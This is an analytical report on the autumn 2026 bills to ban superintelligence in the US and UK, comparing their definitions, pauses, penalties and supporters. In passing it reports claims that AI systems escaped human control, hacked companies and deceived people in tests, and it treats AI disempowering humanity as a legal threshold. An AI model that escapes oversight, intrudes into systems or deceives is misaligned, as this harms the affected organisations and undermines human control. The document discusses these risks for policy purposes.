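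Lehane and Bores may both be right about Massachusetts if OpenAI opposed an earlier proposal and supports the present one. The California endorsements are weaker evidence of a change, because the legislature had already passed all four bills and OpenAI could no longer weaken them. Its support might still have made the governor less likely to veto them. OpenAI's lobbying on a federal bill while Congress is still writing it would be better evidence. Lehane called for Congress to act before it adjourned, and wrote that OpenAI expected to support laws that "materially" raised the safety standard, even if it would have designed them differently.

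## Bills to ban superintelligence and the coalition's position on them, autumn 2026

In September 2026, lawmakers in the United States and Britain proposed laws to prohibit superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the House of Commons on 8 September. The signatories of FLI's statement had agreed on a prohibition without settling which systems it would cover, who would enforce it or what would happen after the two conditions were met. The bills' drafters had to settle these questions, and their choices suit some signatories much better than others.

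### How Sanders came to propose a ban

Sanders had already quoted FLI's statement in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he introduced in the U.S. Senate in March. The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed laws requiring federal approval of AI products before release, giving workers a share of the gains, and keeping data centres from raising electricity bills. In the bill's findings, Sanders reproduced nearly all of the statement's thirty words and credited them to Hinton, Bengio and "other technology leaders", without naming Bannon or Beck, the two signatories most likely to interest a Republican senator.

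Sanders and Casar did not mention the statement when they announced their proposed ban in September. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, they wrote that AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped human control and hacked other companies, and that OpenAI had taken nearly two weeks to discover its breach. They also quoted the three companies' promises to stop or pause development if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and complained that none had taken meaningful steps to keep those promises. FLI's statement may have influenced Sanders, but neither sponsor has said that it led to the proposal.

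Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The former members of Congress who signed the Statement in October 2025 had asked for a conditional ban.

### Two definitions in three weeks

The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence between the announcement and the introduction. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the one-page summary Sanders and Casar released at the announcement, counted a system as superintelligent if its capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. A system would also qualify if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

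The first of these is closer to a definition of AGI, because a system only has to match people. OpenAI released its model Astra on the day of the announcement, and according to Axios the company's president, Greg Brockman, thought it might be powerful enough to count as AGI. If he was right, the bill as first described would have banned Astra.

By 23 September the sponsors had dropped the word "match" from their definition. The Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, which reprints their second press release, gives the new definition as AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity. This is still looser than the wording in the statement's preamble and much closer to the "most cognitive tasks" in FLI's press release.

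The bill also covers less capable systems. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that it would ban AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify its own functions. Other accounts describe a less strict bill. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes self-modification as a warning sign for officials to watch for, and the sponsors' releases refer to supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities. Researchers have already caught chatbots deceiving people in tests, so a strict ban on systems that can deceive would probably cover products on sale today, while a duty to remove the ability might let companies keep selling them once it was removed.

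### A permanent ban and a temporary pause

The statement allows its prohibition to end once the two conditions are met, but the Sanders and Casar ban is permanent. Some of FLI's signatories want superintelligence delayed and others want it never built, and the sponsors chose the second position. A permanent ban is consistent with Fry's view that superintelligence is uncontrollable by definition. Bengio wants scientists to learn how to advance towards it safely, but the bill includes no procedure for showing that they have.

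However, any later Congress could repeal the "permanent" ban by ordinary majorities with the president's signature, without consulting scientists or having strong public support. FLI asked for a prohibition that would be harder to lift than the one in the bill.

The pause covers "advanced" AI, which the sponsors define by the amount of computation used in training. Stan gives the threshold as 10^25 operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about twice that, so Sanders and Casar would stop work at roughly the level FLI proposed in its 2023 pause letter. By 2026 all the leading developers had gone well past that level. Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs, but FLI had promised in its October 2025 release that the signatories were not asking to slow AI development at all. A signatory who relied on that promise could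 support the ban and reject the bill because of the pause.

The pause would begin at once and end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Even opponents of the bill would then have a reason to staff the department, because a president who left its posts empty would prolong the pause.

After the pause, a company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would also have to submit plans before development and win final approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call. The check on plans would come earlier than the one in Tegmark's licensing model.

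Individuals who violated or tried to evade the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty the sponsors compare to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) defines as a legal action that dissolves a company, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business.

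The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban. If superintelligence is as hard to control as the sponsors believe, officials might not be able to destroy it, so the earlier checks would have to provide most of the protection. The sponsors wrote that no "person or entity" may develop superintelligence, but their summary does not specify whether that includes the armed forces. FLI also left this question open.

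### Sobel's bill and ControlAI's draft

Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill defines superintelligence by the harm it could do. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the definition. A system is superintelligent if it can cause "serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert or disable the human authorities responsible for that security or for other relevant functions. Applying the definition does not require comparing the system with a person or deciding how many cognitive domains there are.

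This definition covers only some of the signatories' fears. It includes a machine that could overthrow a government, which Mullen feared, according to Tegmark. It does not include a machine that put most people out of work but left ministers in charge, which Bannon fears, or one that was merely immoral to create, as Moore thinks superintelligence would be. The American definition covers all three machines if they outperform people in most domains, whatever they do afterwards.

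Sobel's bill and the American bill both have rules about "precursors", but define them differently. In the American bill they are abilities that an AI system already has, while in Sobel's they are resources or inputs that could contribute to building a superintelligence, which the government could monitor and restrict. British officials could therefore act before training began, perhaps by controlling access to computing equipment, although the effect would depend on which inputs ministers chose.

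The campaign group ControlAI wrote Sobel's British bill and consulted on Sanders's American one, according to Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), as quoted in RedState's hostile commentary *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026). RedState also repeats an investigative writer's claim that Sanders's bill "was drafted in London", which goes beyond what Perrigo reported.

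RedState emphasises that Jaan Tallinn supports ControlAI and was an early investor in Anthropic. Tallinn also co-founded FLI, so he connects the organisation behind the statement with the group behind the British bill, but this does not show that one led to the other. His stake in Anthropic is also a poor reason for suspicion, because a ban on superintelligence would prevent the company from building what it hopes to build.

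ControlAI's draft US bill, which it shared with congressional offices of both parties, does not include a general pause on advanced AI. Miotti describes superintelligence as swarms of fully autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human can control. He wants the United States and its allies to ban superintelligence at home, seek agreements with other countries one at a time, and use their control over AI chips to check and deter everyone else. He rejects a global regulator. These features make the draft easier for a conservative to support than the Sanders and Casar bill, which includes a pause and would create a new department, but no Republican is known to have introduced ControlAI's draft.

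### One system under five definitions

Suppose a company builds an AI that is better than experts at mathematics and programming but worse at persuasion and planning. The table applies each definition to this AI.

| Text | What counts as superintelligence | Is this system covered? |
|---|---|---|
| FLI's preamble, October 2025 | AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | No |
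| Sanders and Casar, 3 September 2026 | AI that matches or exceeds humans in a broad range of domains or tasks, or could disempower humanity | Possibly |
| Sanders and Casar, 23 September 2026 | AI that exceeds humans in most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Probably not |
| Sobel's bill | AI that can seriously damage British security by overcoming human authorities | Probably not, unless its skill at hacking is enough |
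| ControlAI, in Miotti's description | Fully autonomous swarms that could outcompete humanity and that no human can control | No |

The answers in the second and third rows depend on which humans the system has to beat. The system is worse than experts at persuasion and planning, but it may be better than an average adult at both. If Congress meant the average adult, even the narrower definition of 23 September might cover this system, along with several that companies already sell. FLI avoided this problem by writing "all humans" in its preamble.

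Stan reports that the final definition covers most domains "or tasks", which also leaves unclear what should be counted. Programming is one domain, but a lawyer could divide it into hundreds of tasks, and mathematics into hundreds more. A prosecutor would presumably count tasks, while the system's maker would count domains.

Under the second half of the American definition, the system is probably legal, because it plans too badly to disempower humanity. Sobel's definition is harder to apply. An AI with exceptional programming skill might find flaws in every British ministry's computer networks, and a hostile government could use it to disable them. Whether that makes the system superintelligent depends on whether its "capability" includes what it can do when a person directs it. If so, the bill could ban a powerful hacking tool that nobody would normally call superintelligent.

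The American bill would restrict the system in any case, so its maker might never have to argue about the definition of superintelligence. Training the system would almost certainly have taken more than 10^25 operations, so the maker would have to stop during the pause and apply for a charter afterwards. A system that programs this well could probably also modify its own functions, which is one of the precursor characteristics.

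### What the definitions show

Ball had objected in 2025 that nobody could define superintelligence in law without also banning useful systems. The bills partly support his objection. Sanders and Casar had to correct their first attempt within three weeks, and their second leaves the most important comparison unclear. Vagueness is also more serious in this bill than in FLI's sentence, because American courts can strike down a criminal law that does not give people fair notice of what it forbids. Often nobody will know before training starts whether the finished model will be illegal, even though an engineer could face 20 years in prison.

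The bill contains a workable rule, since officials can measure computation, but the rule covers large models, most of which are not superintelligent. Ball would call this the overreach he predicted. A supporter could answer that the rule leads only to a pause and a charter requirement, and that companies could resume building useful systems once chartered. That answer is reasonable if the department works quickly, but less so if it takes years to open.

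Sobel's definition is better evidence against Ball because it describes what people fear and doesn't restrict medical research. But it would be hard to prove that a system meets the definition. Officials would have to show, without letting the system try, that it could overcome the government, and the company's experts would disagree with theirs. The power to restrict precursors reduces this difficulty but doesn't remove it, since officials would still have to decide which inputs could lead to a forbidden system.

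### Who supported the bills

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the American bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, names two of them. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, expected superintelligence to turn out either very well or very badly and did not think anyone should take that gamble. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke only for himself, thought the current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. The report also mentions unnamed supporters, including outside experts, and some of the October signatories may be among them.

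Bannon favoured an executive order over legislation at FLI's assembly, eight days before the bill's introduction. He and Sanders have both opposed new data centres. Bannon would probably welcome the penalties for executives, but a permanent federal department and a treaty with Beijing fit less easily with his other politics.

Sanders and Casar did not name Beck, or any other well-known conservative signatory, as a supporter. Beck's view of the bill is unclear. He feared losing control of AI enough to sign FLI's statement, but he also said he worried that China would continue if America stopped.

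Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, the conservative strategist who had explained the religious right's objections to superintelligence, would not endorse the ban. According to Roll Call, he thought Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking the subject seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Earlier that month he had called for Trump and Xi to make an enforceable deal to end reckless competition. He and Sanders agree about the danger and about talking to China, but disagree about the ban.

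The left did not automatically support a ban either. Ro Khanna, a progressive Democrat from California, asked for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", which falls well short of a ban. Governors Wes Moore of Maryland and Gavin Newsom of California, both possible Democratic presidential candidates, also proposed regulation or oversight that month.

Neither sponsor of the American bill is a Republican, and they announced no Republican co-sponsor. The closest Republican proposal is a bill that Josh Hawley, a senator from Missouri, introduced in September 2025, before FLI's statement. It would create a federal programme for testing advanced AI. The text on congress.wiki provides for independent assessments and plans for containing dangerous systems. Officials would also help Congress determine whether AI might reach superintelligence or escape human oversight. Hawley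 accepted that superintelligence was a proper subject for legislation, but he proposed to study the risk before deciding what to prohibit.

The British bill kept its cross-party support better. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Its narrower definition and the absence of a general pause may have helped. But signing a letter to a prime minister carries little more political risk than signing FLI's statement, and these lawmakers did not have to vote on anything.

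### The case against the American bill

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, called the ban "a profound mistake". Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families, and that many of the worst risks are still speculative. He wanted safety research to continue alongside development. He also warned that China would not stop even if the United States did, so a ban would give Beijing a strategic advantage without removing the danger.

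Castro treated the bill as a ban on advances in AI. That describes the temporary pause fairly but the permanent ban poorly, because the ban allows any system below the threshold of superintelligence. The risks were also less speculative in September 2026 than a year earlier, because AI agents had broken into real companies. Those incidents show that developers had trouble containing much weaker systems, though they do not prove that a superintelligence would be uncontrollable.

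His point about China is stronger. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but its ban and pause would take effect whether or not other countries agreed. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory pause without such an agreement. Sanders compared the task to nuclear arms control and noted that Ronald Reagan had negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev. That comparison supports a treaty more than it supports the bill, because Reagan did not give up American missiles before the Soviet Union had agreed to give up its own.

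### The White House

Trump, who had dismissed warnings about AI as a hoax, told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He said that he would call the technology "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake, and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

The change of name makes it harder for supporters of a prohibition to separate superintelligence from the AI that people use every day, as FLI's signatories had tried to do. If the president uses one word for both, voters may think a ban on superintelligence would ban their chatbots, and a promise to win the race to superintelligence may sound like ordinary support for industry.

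His administration accepted some oversight. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that in June he signed an executive order creating a voluntary process for developers to share their most advanced models with the government before release, and that he later announced plans for an AI Force and an "AI czar" to lead federal policy. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but they face no legal penalty for breaking these promises.

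The accord is nearly the opposite of the Sanders and Casar bill. The bill's sponsors had argued for it partly by citing promises that companies had broken, and Casar complained that relying on an industry's own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". A supporter of the accord could reply that companies can start work on audits immediately, while a new cabinet department would take a long time to set up. But the accord does not stop a company that passes its audits from building superintelligence.

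Vice President J.D. Vance is sometimes quoted as a sympathiser. Miotti wrote that Vance had told AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop", but did not give the date or occasion, so the remark is weak evidence of Vance's position. It is also advice to companies. Vance may want them to stop voluntarily but still oppose a law that forces them to, and the president he serves opposes such a law.

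A bipartisan group of ten House members asked their leaders in September to speed up several pending bills on AI oversight, according to ExecutiveGov. WKAR reports that the Republican leadership scheduled a vote on a narrower bill to protect electricity customers from the costs of new data centres. That bill addresses a common complaint about AI but does not restrict what developers may build.

### The bills' prospects

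Sobel's bill was due for its second reading, the first debate on its principles, on 13 November 2026. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described it as unlikely to get much further, because bills from individual MPs rarely become law and the government did not support this one. Ministers had told the bill's supporters that a ban was not the right approach, and had also rejected a "kill switch" for shutting down AI in an emergency. But Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted a general AI bill, which might give Sobel another chance to propose his prohibition as an amendment.

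The American bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and it did not yet have a number when its sponsors presented it. Sanders was still demanding both the pause and the ban in early December. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce theirs, with Democrats in charge of the committees that decide which bills to consider.
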